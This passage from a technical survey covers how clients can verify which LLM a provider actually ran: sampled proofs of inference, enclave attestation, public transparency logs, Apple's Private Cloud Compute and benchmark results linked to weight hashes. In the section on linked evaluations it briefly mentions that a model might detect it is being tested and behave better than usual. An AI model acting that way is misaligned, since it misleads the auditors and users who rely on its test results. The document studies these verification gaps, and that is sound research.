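Even five chunks took 21 minutes to prove. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do without SNARKs altogether. The server commits to the activations with a Merkle tree, having already committed to the weights. The client then checks one random path through the network:

1. It picks a random neuron in the output layer.
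2. The server opens that neuron's activation, the activations of all neurons that feed into it, and the weights between them.
3. The client recomputes the neuron. If the inputs are 3 and 4, the weights are 2 and −1, and the network replaces negative results with zero, the activation must be $6 - 4 = 2$.
4. The client picks one of the input neurons at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the prompt.

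Checking isolated neurons worked less well in experiments. Two models often behave almost identically in early layers and diverge only in late ones, so a check on a random early neuron tends to pass even if the other model produced the output.

This test's guarantee depends on how the server cheats, and Anchuri and colleagues define three levels of soundness. *Other-model soundness* covers a server that runs a different model and commits to the trace that model really produced. *Strong other-model soundness* covers a server that takes its answer from a different model but may forge the trace in any way. *Full soundness* covers any answer and any trace.

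The theorem covers only other-model soundness and needs two assumptions. The first, trace separation, is that if two models give sufficiently different outputs for a query, their traces also differ by a certain amount, except with probability $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sep}}$. The second is that the test accepts a trace this far from the correct one with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tst}}$. A substitute model then passes with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{tst}}$. Neither assumption has been proved for real networks, so the evidence is experimental.

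One experiment compared two image classifiers with the same ResNet-18 architecture, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. Both models were given pictures of dogs, and the discrepancy measured how far the second model's activations were from satisfying the first model's equations. An honest trace would give zero apart from rounding, but over 176,100 random paths, the average discrepancy along a path never fell below 0.070. In another comparison, between the chat version of Llama-2-7B and its base model, the discrepancy grew from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last, over 25 text sequences.

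They then tried to forge traces by starting from the answer and using gradient descent to search for activations that would fit the committed Llama model. Across about 3.5 million paths, the discrepancy stayed above 0.37. This obvious attack failed, but a cleverer attacker might do better.

Full soundness fails because a server can change one neuron in a layer of $N$, and a random path passes through that neuron with probability $1/N$. With 4,096 neurons in a layer, the client would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching the change. A server could also run the right model honestly and then raise the score of one token in the output layer. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a random path starts at the altered score with probability 1/32,000. The test is therefore useful for catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, but it would rarely catch one that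 makes a small change to control a particular answer.

In return, the lightweight proof is much faster than zkLLM. For Llama-2-7B on one consumer GPU, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference and 2.4 seconds to check it on the same machine. The lightweight proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights.

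### Checking the floating-point run itself

With FlashProve-Next, the server keeps using floating-point arithmetic, and Song's software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step. After the reply, the prover commits to these records. For each sampled step, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output lies within an error bound for that operation.

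The error bound has to depend on the numbers being added. Suppose a step adds the products 100 and −99, and rounding can change each by 0.1%. The correct answer is 1, but an honest server could be off by $0.1 + 0.099 = 0.199$, or about 20%. A fixed tolerance of 1% would reject that server, and raising it to 20% would let a dishonest server alter other results substantially. FlashProve-Next therefore computes the bound from the sizes of the products, not the size of their sum.

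Rounding errors don't accumulate across checks, because each check starts from the server's own recorded inputs. Song also tried checking whole layers at once. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, the rigorous bound for a layer was typically around $10^{87}$ times larger than the layer's actual contribution, so any output would have passed.

The commitment covers the weights, the hidden prompt and the rule for choosing tokens, so a provider can prove a reply without showing the client the prompt. It also covers the key that generates the random choices, so the provider can't keep switching keys until it gets a reply it likes. Unlike FlashProve's commitment, this one can be reused without limit, because the prover opens the encoded weights inside the zero-knowledge proof, and the client sees which positions were opened but not the values there.

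#### Why there are three pools

FlashProve-Next samples steps in proportion to the computation they require, so a provider can't hide a shortcut in a large step among thousands of small, correct ones. Sampling from a single pool would still be unsafe. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, writing the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could use a smaller model for the entire reply and leave about 95% of the pool correct. FlashProve-Next therefore samples separately from the processing of the input, the computation behind the generated tokens, and the choice of each token.

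Another shortcut exploits the fact that any weight times zero is zero. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a simulated cheater skipped every other layer and recorded zeros as the inputs to the missing steps. This saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation counted as bad. To fix this, Song counts a step as bad if anything it depends on, up to three levels back, is bad. The paper gives the resulting bad fraction as 38% in the text but 98.7% in a table, and only the higher figure exceeds the default threshold of 50%.

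More ordinary cheating was easier to detect. Replacing Qwen3-0.6B with a smaller model made 82% of the computation bad even before the fix, and storing its weights at 4 bits made 68% bad. With the fix, both figures rose to 100%.

#### Full models, parts and estimates

Song reports results at several levels of completeness:

| Model | What the test covered | Samples | Total proving time | Checking time |
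|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | A full reply | 315 | 3,878 s | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | A full reply, with an outside seed | 153 | 570 s | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B | A full reply | 6 | 273 s | 7.2 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64 blocks of weights, shown openly | – | 1.5 s | 0.02 s |
| 70B and 400B models | Estimated size of part of the proof | – | – | – |

The first run used a weaker GPU than the others and traced dependencies back only one level instead of three. Qwen3-4B had six samples, two per pool, so a pool that was half bad would go undetected one time in four. The 30B test hid the activations but not the weights, and nothing connected its result to the text the server sent. Therefore, only a model with 600 million parameters has complete proofs with the intended number of samples.

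Even with sampling, these proofs are still slow. The 570-second proof took about 103 times as long as generating the reply, a worse ratio than FlashProve's, even though FlashProve proves every step. There are few samples, but hiding the weights, the prompt and the choice of samples adds a lot of work to each one. Song suggests proving about 1% of replies.

Recording the trace also slows the server. An early version reduced the speed of Qwen3-0.6B by between 53% and 85%. A later version, tested on Qwen3-4B, reduced it by between 1% and 13%, depending on the load.

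### What can still pass

With the default settings, the theorem guarantees nothing about a trace in which less than half of each pool is bad. Song describes this as a provider being able to skip just under half of the computation on every reply. Such a provider would still need luck, because one bad step in the sample makes the proof fail. The formula for retries shows how much luck. With 105 samples, a cheater can expect about one success if the bad fraction is:

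| Attempts | Bad fraction that passes about once |
|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ (about a thousand) | 6% |
| $2^{20}$ (about a million) | 12% |
| $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) | 23% |
| $2^{64}$ | 34% |

A sampled proof can't establish consistent model use, which requires every accepted answer to be exactly what the committed model gives, because sampling can miss small but important changes. Suppose a provider runs the right model but deletes the word "not" from a 300-token reply, and the model continues normally from there. One token choice in 300 is bad, and 105 samples include it only 30% of the time. If the provider can retry, it will usually succeed by the second attempt. Song explicitly excludes this kind of tampering and aims only to stop providers from saving large amounts of computation.

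The error bounds also let a provider skip some of the computation. In attention, many earlier tokens get so little weight that ignoring them changes the result by less than rounding does. Song measured how much computation a provider running Qwen3-4B could skip if it knew in advance which tokens to ignore. It could skip 12–15% with 4,096 tokens of text and 52–55% with 32,768, without any step counting as bad. Recording one more number for each attention calculation reduced this to 6–8% and 33–37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to ignore, so it would skip less.

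### How a missing proof can leak a secret

Song objected to FlashProve partly because failed proofs can reveal secrets. Suppose a question pushes the computation outside the allowed error if the hidden prompt is text A, but not if it is text B. A client that asks this question and gets a reply without a proof learns that the prompt is A rather than B.

Making failures rare isn't enough, because if one honest reply in $2^{20}$ fails, a client that sends $2^{20}$ requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Announcing a general outage whenever a proof fails reveals the same information through the outage's timing. Song concludes that rounding must never make an honest computation fail. The provider can safely report a crashed machine as an outage, because the crash doesn't depend on the secrets.

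The error bounds achieve this if the hardware and its software stay within them. Song found no violations in 392,928 steps from two small models, or in 1.85 million from five models on a newer GPU. But a default setting in PyTorch, the software that ran the two small models, put 2,268 of 3,024 tested results for Qwen3-0.6B out of range, by a factor of up to 31. Turning the setting off, together with another change in precision, slowed the server by 1% to 3%. Looser bounds would also have prevented the failures, but they would have made cheating easier.

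Honest failures also weaken the client's position because they give a cheating server an excuse. When an outsider picks the sample, the server can see that it is about to be caught and claim that its machine crashed. Lim and Yong let each service decide how to punish a missing proof. A strict penalty is fair only if honest servers almost never fail to produce one.

### Checks that need the weights or a second run

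Someone who has the model's weights can check a reply with far less computation than a SNARK would require. That could be anyone if the model is open-weight, but only the provider or an auditor it trusts if the model is closed.

TOPLOC, a 2025 method, has the server send a fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished text through the model once and compares the values, allowing for small differences between GPUs. DiFR, also from 2025, either reruns the model with the same random seed and compares the chosen tokens, or compares a compressed form of the activations. According to Song, it scores above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, at distinguishing honest servers from ones using 4-bit weights. Both methods require the checker to see the full prompt, including any hidden part.

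Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, avoid the second run. The server commits to its activations, and a checker with the weights recomputes a few entries in selected layers. The researchers first choose the layers where tampering is most likely to change the output. Since a cheater could learn this rule and tamper elsewhere, they also propose choosing layers at random part of the time. If the checker examines a tampered layer with probability $p$, and a fraction $\rho$ of its entries are wrong, then $k$ samples catch the cheater with probability at least

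$$p\left[1 - (1-\rho)^k\right].$$

For $p = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, this is 44%. Taking more samples within the layer cannot raise it above 50%.

In the paper's own tests on Llama-2-13B, the method detected 96% of attacks and TOPLOC detected 83%. The attacks included altering prompts and adding noise to the weights. These rates are averages over a chosen set of attacks, so they don't predict how well either method would detect an attack that a provider designed to evade it.

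Encrypted inference, in which the server runs the model without being able to read the prompt, can also help with checking. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) have the client hide three extra tokens among its own and compare the model's output scores for them with a list that a trusted party computed earlier. Honest runs differed from each other by at most 11 on the paper's distance measure, while even one step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 471. But a server that leaves out one token at random from a 100-token prompt has a 97% chance of missing the three extra tokens and escaping detection.

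| Method | What the checker needs | Work for the checker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Weights, full prompt | One pass through the model (71 GB of GPU memory for Llama-2-13B) | Can miss changes that barely affect the last layer |
| DiFR | Weights, full prompt, random seed for comparing tokens | A second run | No use to clients of closed models |
| Baser and colleagues | Weights | 12 ms, no GPU | Misses tampering outside the sampled entries |
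| Pal and colleagues | A trusted list of scores | Comparing a few scores | Server can skip part of the prompt; encrypted inference is slow |

A client without the weights could instead send its request to two servers and compare the answers. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol that works if at least one server is honest. When the servers disagree, they repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until a single step remains, which the client checks itself. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. But two honest servers must get exactly the same result, which floating-point arithmetic doesn't ensure. Verde, a 2025 system of this type, forces a fixed order of operations. Song reports that this slows inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

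## Making a commitment name one known model: attested serving, public logs and linked audits

To a client, the commitment $c$ is only a string. A valid proof shows that the model behind $c$ produced the answer, but not whether that model is the one the provider advertises, how good it is, or whether other clients received the same string.

Anyone can compute $c$ for an open-weight model from the published files, but for a closed model someone has to vouch for $c$. Suppose a developer signs a statement that $c$ is the commitment to its model Atlas. A customer of a routing service can then compare the service's commitment with the developer's, so the service can't substitute another model. But a customer who suspects the developer learns little from the signature, since the developer could give the name Atlas to any model.

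### Hashing the weights inside an enclave

In attested serving, an enclave hashes the weights, runs the model and signs the replies. The measurement made at launch often doesn't include the weights, because they are too large to put in the program image and reach the enclave later. The steps below combine the key release described in NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* with the hashing used by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*:

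1. The enclave starts from an image that contains the inference server and the code that loads the model. The hardware measures this image.
2. The enclave generates a key pair and obtains an attestation from the GPU.
3. A key server compares the evidence from the CPU and GPU with its reference values. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and hashes them as it loads them.
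5. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the measurement, the weight hash and the enclave's public key.
6. The client checks the attestation, compares the weight hash with the one it expects, and sends an encrypted prompt. The enclave signs the reply together with a hash of the prompt.

Step 3 protects the provider by keeping the weights unreadable on any machine that runs unapproved software. It doesn't help the client identify the model, since the provider usually decides what the key server accepts. The client relies on steps 4 and 5 for that.

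In step 4, the enclave must hash the same bytes it loads. If it hashed a file on the host's disk and then read the file again to load it, the host could swap the file between the two reads.

Intel's TDX has registers for recording what an enclave loads after launch. A register with value $R$ can change only by taking in a new item, such as the weights $W$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(W)).$$

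Software can add items to the register but can't remove them, so an enclave that records every model it loads can't later hide one. Rezabek and colleagues describe how a TDX attestation also has a 64-byte field that the enclave fills in, which is enough for two 32-byte hashes. AMD's SEV-SNP has no such registers, so the measured program has to put the weight hash in the data it asks the chip to sign.

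The weight hash alone still leaves a provider many ways to change the answers:

| What the evidence has to cover | What a provider could do if it didn't |
|---|---|
| Weights | Load a smaller or retrained model |
| Inference program and its settings | Skip layers, shorten the context or return stored answers |
| Prompt template and hidden prompt | Give the model different instructions |
| GPU firmware and security mode | Compute something else, or read prompts from GPU memory |
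| Administrator access and runtime policy | Log in after launch and change the program |

NVIDIA's guide tells providers to leave unnecessary packages out of the image and disable interactive administrator access. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has the key server check reference values for both the CPU and the GPU. To keep its hidden prompt secret, a provider can include a hiding commitment to it instead of an ordinary hash.

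Vendors of commercial products of this kind mainly promise privacy. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, says that its encrypted service is intended to keep everyone involved in running it, including Cohere, from reading prompts and replies. A client that also wants to know which model answered has to check whether the attestation covers the weights, and has to assume that nobody has extracted the chip's attestation key.

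### What the enclave costs

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, in an AWS Nitro enclave, which is Amazon's own type of TEE. They compared it with ordinary processors and with a GPU:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | \$5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | \$2.61 | 52.6% |
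| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit weights | 3.54 | \$3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights | 202 | \$0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave made the model only 10% slower. It cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine, with half its cores outside the enclave. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches the four-core test without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in the table.

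Most of that difference comes from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that an enclave with a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't build one. Their prototype was slow, but still faster than THOR, which protects prompts without trusted hardware by computing on encrypted data. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that THOR generates about 0.2 tokens per second.

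### How a public log exposes a split view

In a split view, some customers get $c_1$, a commitment to the large model, and the rest get $c_2$, a commitment to a cheaper one. Customers could discover this by comparing their commitments, but most of them don't know each other. A public log solves this if every client rejects any commitment that isn't listed there under the model's name. The provider then has to list both $c_1$ and $c_2$ under the name Atlas, and anyone can see that the name has two commitments.

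For this to work, the operator of the log must not be able to remove or change entries unnoticed. Logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. With four entries, the root of the tree is

$$R_4 = H\big(H(e_1, e_2),\, H(e_3, e_4)\big).$$

The operator signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the root. To prove that $e_3$ is in the log, the operator sends the client $e_4$ and $H(e_1, e_2)$, and the client recomputes $R_4$. In a log with a million entries, this proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

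When the operator adds a fifth entry, the new root is $R_5 = H(R_4, e_5)$. Anyone who kept $R_4$ needs only $e_5$ to check that the new log contains the old one unchanged. If the operator had replaced $e_2$ in the meantime, the roots wouldn't match.

The operator could still keep two logs, one with $c_1$ and one with $c_2$, and show them to different clients. Each log would pass these checks. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes the usual defense, in which independent witnesses check that the log only grows and countersign its checkpoints. An honest witness that has signed a checkpoint with five entries refuses to sign another with five entries and a different root.

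If clients require signatures from four of five witnesses, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to maintain two versions of the log. Stolen witness keys are a weak point because witnesses keep no history of what they signed, which makes misuse hard to detect. For this reason, transparency.dev proposes running witnesses in enclaves.

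A log doesn't show which client received which commitment, and two entries for one model name can have an innocent explanation, such as an update that reaches some regions before others. The log therefore needs a rule about what providers may list. For example, each model name could have only one valid commitment at a time, with a start and end date. Two entries with overlapping dates would then be evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew who had received the cheaper model.

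### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to run iPhone and Mac AI features that are too demanding for the device, while protecting users' data. It is the best-documented large service that combines attestation with a public log.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the log contains measurements of all code that runs on the servers. Before sending a request, a phone checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. If the hardware's attestations are accurate, Apple can't secretly run a special version for one user, because that user's phone would not send it any requests.

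Apple also publishes the software itself, which researchers can compare with the log and run in a virtual environment on a Mac. It promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it or when relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Phones may therefore send data to a release before outsiders can examine it, but the log prevents Apple from later denying that it used that release.

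*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes between reviews by the provider, by third parties and by the wider community. PCC has had all three. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the auditor Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it prepares PCC servers, for the year to April 2026. Outside researchers look for flaws, and according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), one received \$150,000 for finding a vulnerability. The log can show that everyone gets the same code, but not that the code is free of bugs.

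PCC also makes it hard to direct a chosen user to a particular server. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address, and the system assigns servers without information identifying the user. This complements a log, because a provider with two valid releases couldn't easily send the worse one to chosen users. A commercial API that identifies customers by their accounts lacks this protection.

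#### What outsiders could and couldn't confirm

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the PCC protocol. They also found limits to what outsiders can verify. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and the builds aren't reproducible, so researchers can't compile the published code and get exactly the program in the log.

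In one experiment, they overwrote the signature on a token that a device uses to show it is allowed to use PCC. The published code checks this signature, but the servers accepted the altered token, so reading the source code isn't enough to know what the servers do. A valid request still needed a second kind of token, so the altered token alone didn't give outsiders access. One possible explanation for why the servers accepted it is a setting that switches the check off. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, lists settings and files that Apple can use to manage a server's behavior while it runs.

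According to Apple, model files on PCC servers have the same integrity protection as code. However, Dittmar and colleagues couldn't look up which model had answered them, so they repeated some of their requests and compared the answers to find out whether it had changed between December 2025 and early March 2026. The answers stayed the same, although Apple's new model had been in the news in January.

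They also tested the model on MMLU. When they used Apple's method of giving five examples first, it scored lower than Apple had reported. They suspected that the gap came mainly from differences in setup, but couldn't rule out that Apple had tested a slightly different model. They could have checked this if Apple's score had been tied to a logged hash of the model's weights.

#### Who holds the attestation keys

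Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple were dishonest, it could sign an attestation that named a logged release while a server ran different software, and the log would look normal.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple's own keys would then not be enough to produce a false attestation. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

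Google's own service, Private AI Compute, began with less public evidence. Google said an external auditor had validated the initial design and that it would later add ways for others to verify it. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected parts, including the transparency log. *OpenPcc* still describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify.

### Benchmark results tied to a weight hash

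A log can show that everyone has the same commitment, but not how well the model performs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) links the commitment to test results. The provider proves that the model produced each of its answers to a benchmark, and every proof contains the same weight hash $H(W)$. Later, a customer can demand a proof for an ordinary reply and check that it also contains $H(W)$.

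Suppose a model answers 870 of 1,000 public test questions correctly. The provider publishes 1,000 proofs, and anyone can verify them, compare the answers with the correct ones and calculate the score of 87%. They should also check that no question is missing, because the provider could leave out the ones the model got wrong.

Publishing every answer also lets outsiders look for problems the provider didn't report, such as a face-recognition model that is less accurate for some groups. But a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The provider can avoid this with another SNARK, which proves that all 1,000 proofs are valid and reveals only the score. This takes more computation, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score.

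South and colleagues built the system on EZKL, the open-source proving tool, and tested it on small models. The proving key in the last column is a file that the prover has to keep in memory:

| Model | Parameters | Time per proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
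| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

At 3.1 seconds per proof, testing the image classifier on 10,000 pictures would take 8.6 hours. For nanoGPT, proving a single token took 46 minutes, so proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine. Several machines can prove different tokens in parallel. South and colleagues ran nanoGPT on only a sample of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, so they showed that the method works for a language model but didn't fully evaluate one.

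Faster provers make the design much more practical. FlashProve takes 9.2 seconds per request, so one GPU could prove one-token answers to all 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set in about 36 hours, if each question fits into 1,024 tokens.

After the benchmark, South and colleagues expect customers to challenge only some replies, at random or when an answer looks suspicious. They suggest charging customers for each challenge and rewarding them if the provider fails it. If a challenge costs \$2 and one in 20 exposes cheating, a reward of \$40 covers the customer's costs on average.

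#### What the link can't fix

South and colleagues give the example of a vendor that gives a model safety training that somewhat lowers its performance, publishes the safety results, and then serves the version without that training. The two versions have different weights, so a challenge would expose the switch.

The link doesn't help if the same weights produce misleading test results. A provider could train the model on the test questions, or the model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. South and colleagues acknowledge that models can be built to do well on particular benchmarks, and say their evidence is only as useful as the evaluation.

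Another gap is that $H(W)$ covers only the weights, not the instructions given to the model. A provider could run a safety benchmark with a hidden prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests, then omit it for customers. The prompt is part of the input to each proof, so a client would have to check that its own proof and the benchmark proofs use the same prompt.

### Running the evaluation in an enclave

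Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves instead of SNARKs, which lets the auditor keep the test questions secret. Neither the provider nor the auditor has to show the other its files. Their system has three protocols:

1. *Prepare* is optional. The provider sends its model $M$ to an enclave, which stores the weights with fewer bits to produce a smaller version $M_q$. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the hashes of $M$ and $M_q$.
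2. *Audit*: The provider sends $M_q$ to an enclave, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result $R$. Its attestation covers $R$ and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and goes into a public log.
3. *Inference*: An enclave downloads these attestations and loads the model. If the model's hash doesn't match, the enclave stops. Otherwise it answers the user's prompt and returns an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and $R$.

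A user who receives a harmful answer can show this last attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The secret questions also make it harder to train a model to pass the test, because the provider sees only the overall result. But they don't stop a model from behaving differently when it recognizes a test, and the public has to trust that the auditor chose good questions.

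The team ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The 4-bit model $M_q$, running in the enclave, produced toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit model $M$ on a GPU. On MMLU, its accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower. The *Prepare* protocol lets a provider serve $M$ based on an audit of $M_q$. The attested link between them shows that $M_q$ was derived from $M$, but it doesn't show that the audit result also holds for $M$, since the two models can score this differently.

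Random sampling caused further differences. The same 4-bit model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on the three CPU setups. A provider that could repeat an audit and publish only the best result might gain several points without changing the model. An auditor could prevent this by fixing the random seed in the test program, or the log could record the start of every audit so that missing results would be noticeable.

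The enclave handled a model with 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT, but everyone has to trust its manufacturer, Amazon in this prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE. The result is reliable if at least one of them is sound, but a flaw in any of them could leak the weights and the test questions.

### When the provider updates the model

Even a small change to the weights gives a new hash, so an old test result doesn't apply to the new model. In South and colleagues' design, the provider has to prove the whole benchmark again. The old evidence still applies to the old model. They point out that an auditor can also request a new test of the old model later, for example after someone discovers a bias.

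In *Attestable Audits*, an enclave won't load an updated model under the old attestation, so the provider has to run a new audit. This takes much less computation than proving the benchmark again. Schnabl and colleagues say the *Prepare* protocol could also cover further training. An attestation could then show that the new model came from the audited one, but a new audit would still be needed because further training can remove safety behavior.

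Old attestations don't expire by themselves. A provider could go back to an outdated model that once passed its audit, and the enclave would accept it. Clients therefore need to check that the model's hash is in the log and that it belongs to the current version. Start and end dates for each commitment would also help, since a client could reject a model whose period had ended.

### Evidence about a model's size

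*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) found that a valid proof of inference doesn't show that the provider performed the amount of computation it declared.

For a client that cares only about quality, a linked benchmark largely answers this worry. If the committed model scores 87% on a test the client trusts, the client gets a model of that quality, however much computation it uses. The benchmark doesn't help a client that pays by model size, or a regulator whose rules depend on size, because a score doesn't show how much computation produced it, even if the benchmark is run in an enclave.

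If $c$ matches a published model, or one that an auditor has inspected, the client knows which model the provider committed to, and therefore its size. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* could run a program that examines the weights, but the prototype tested only the model's answers. Gong and colleagues say that behavioral tests and comparisons with reference models may catch exaggerated claims, though they didn't evaluate such checks.

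Attested serving gives more direct evidence of the work done. If the measured program carries out every operation of the declared model, and the CPU and GPU work as specified, the attestation shows that the machine did that computation for the reply. It doesn't show that the computation improved the answer.
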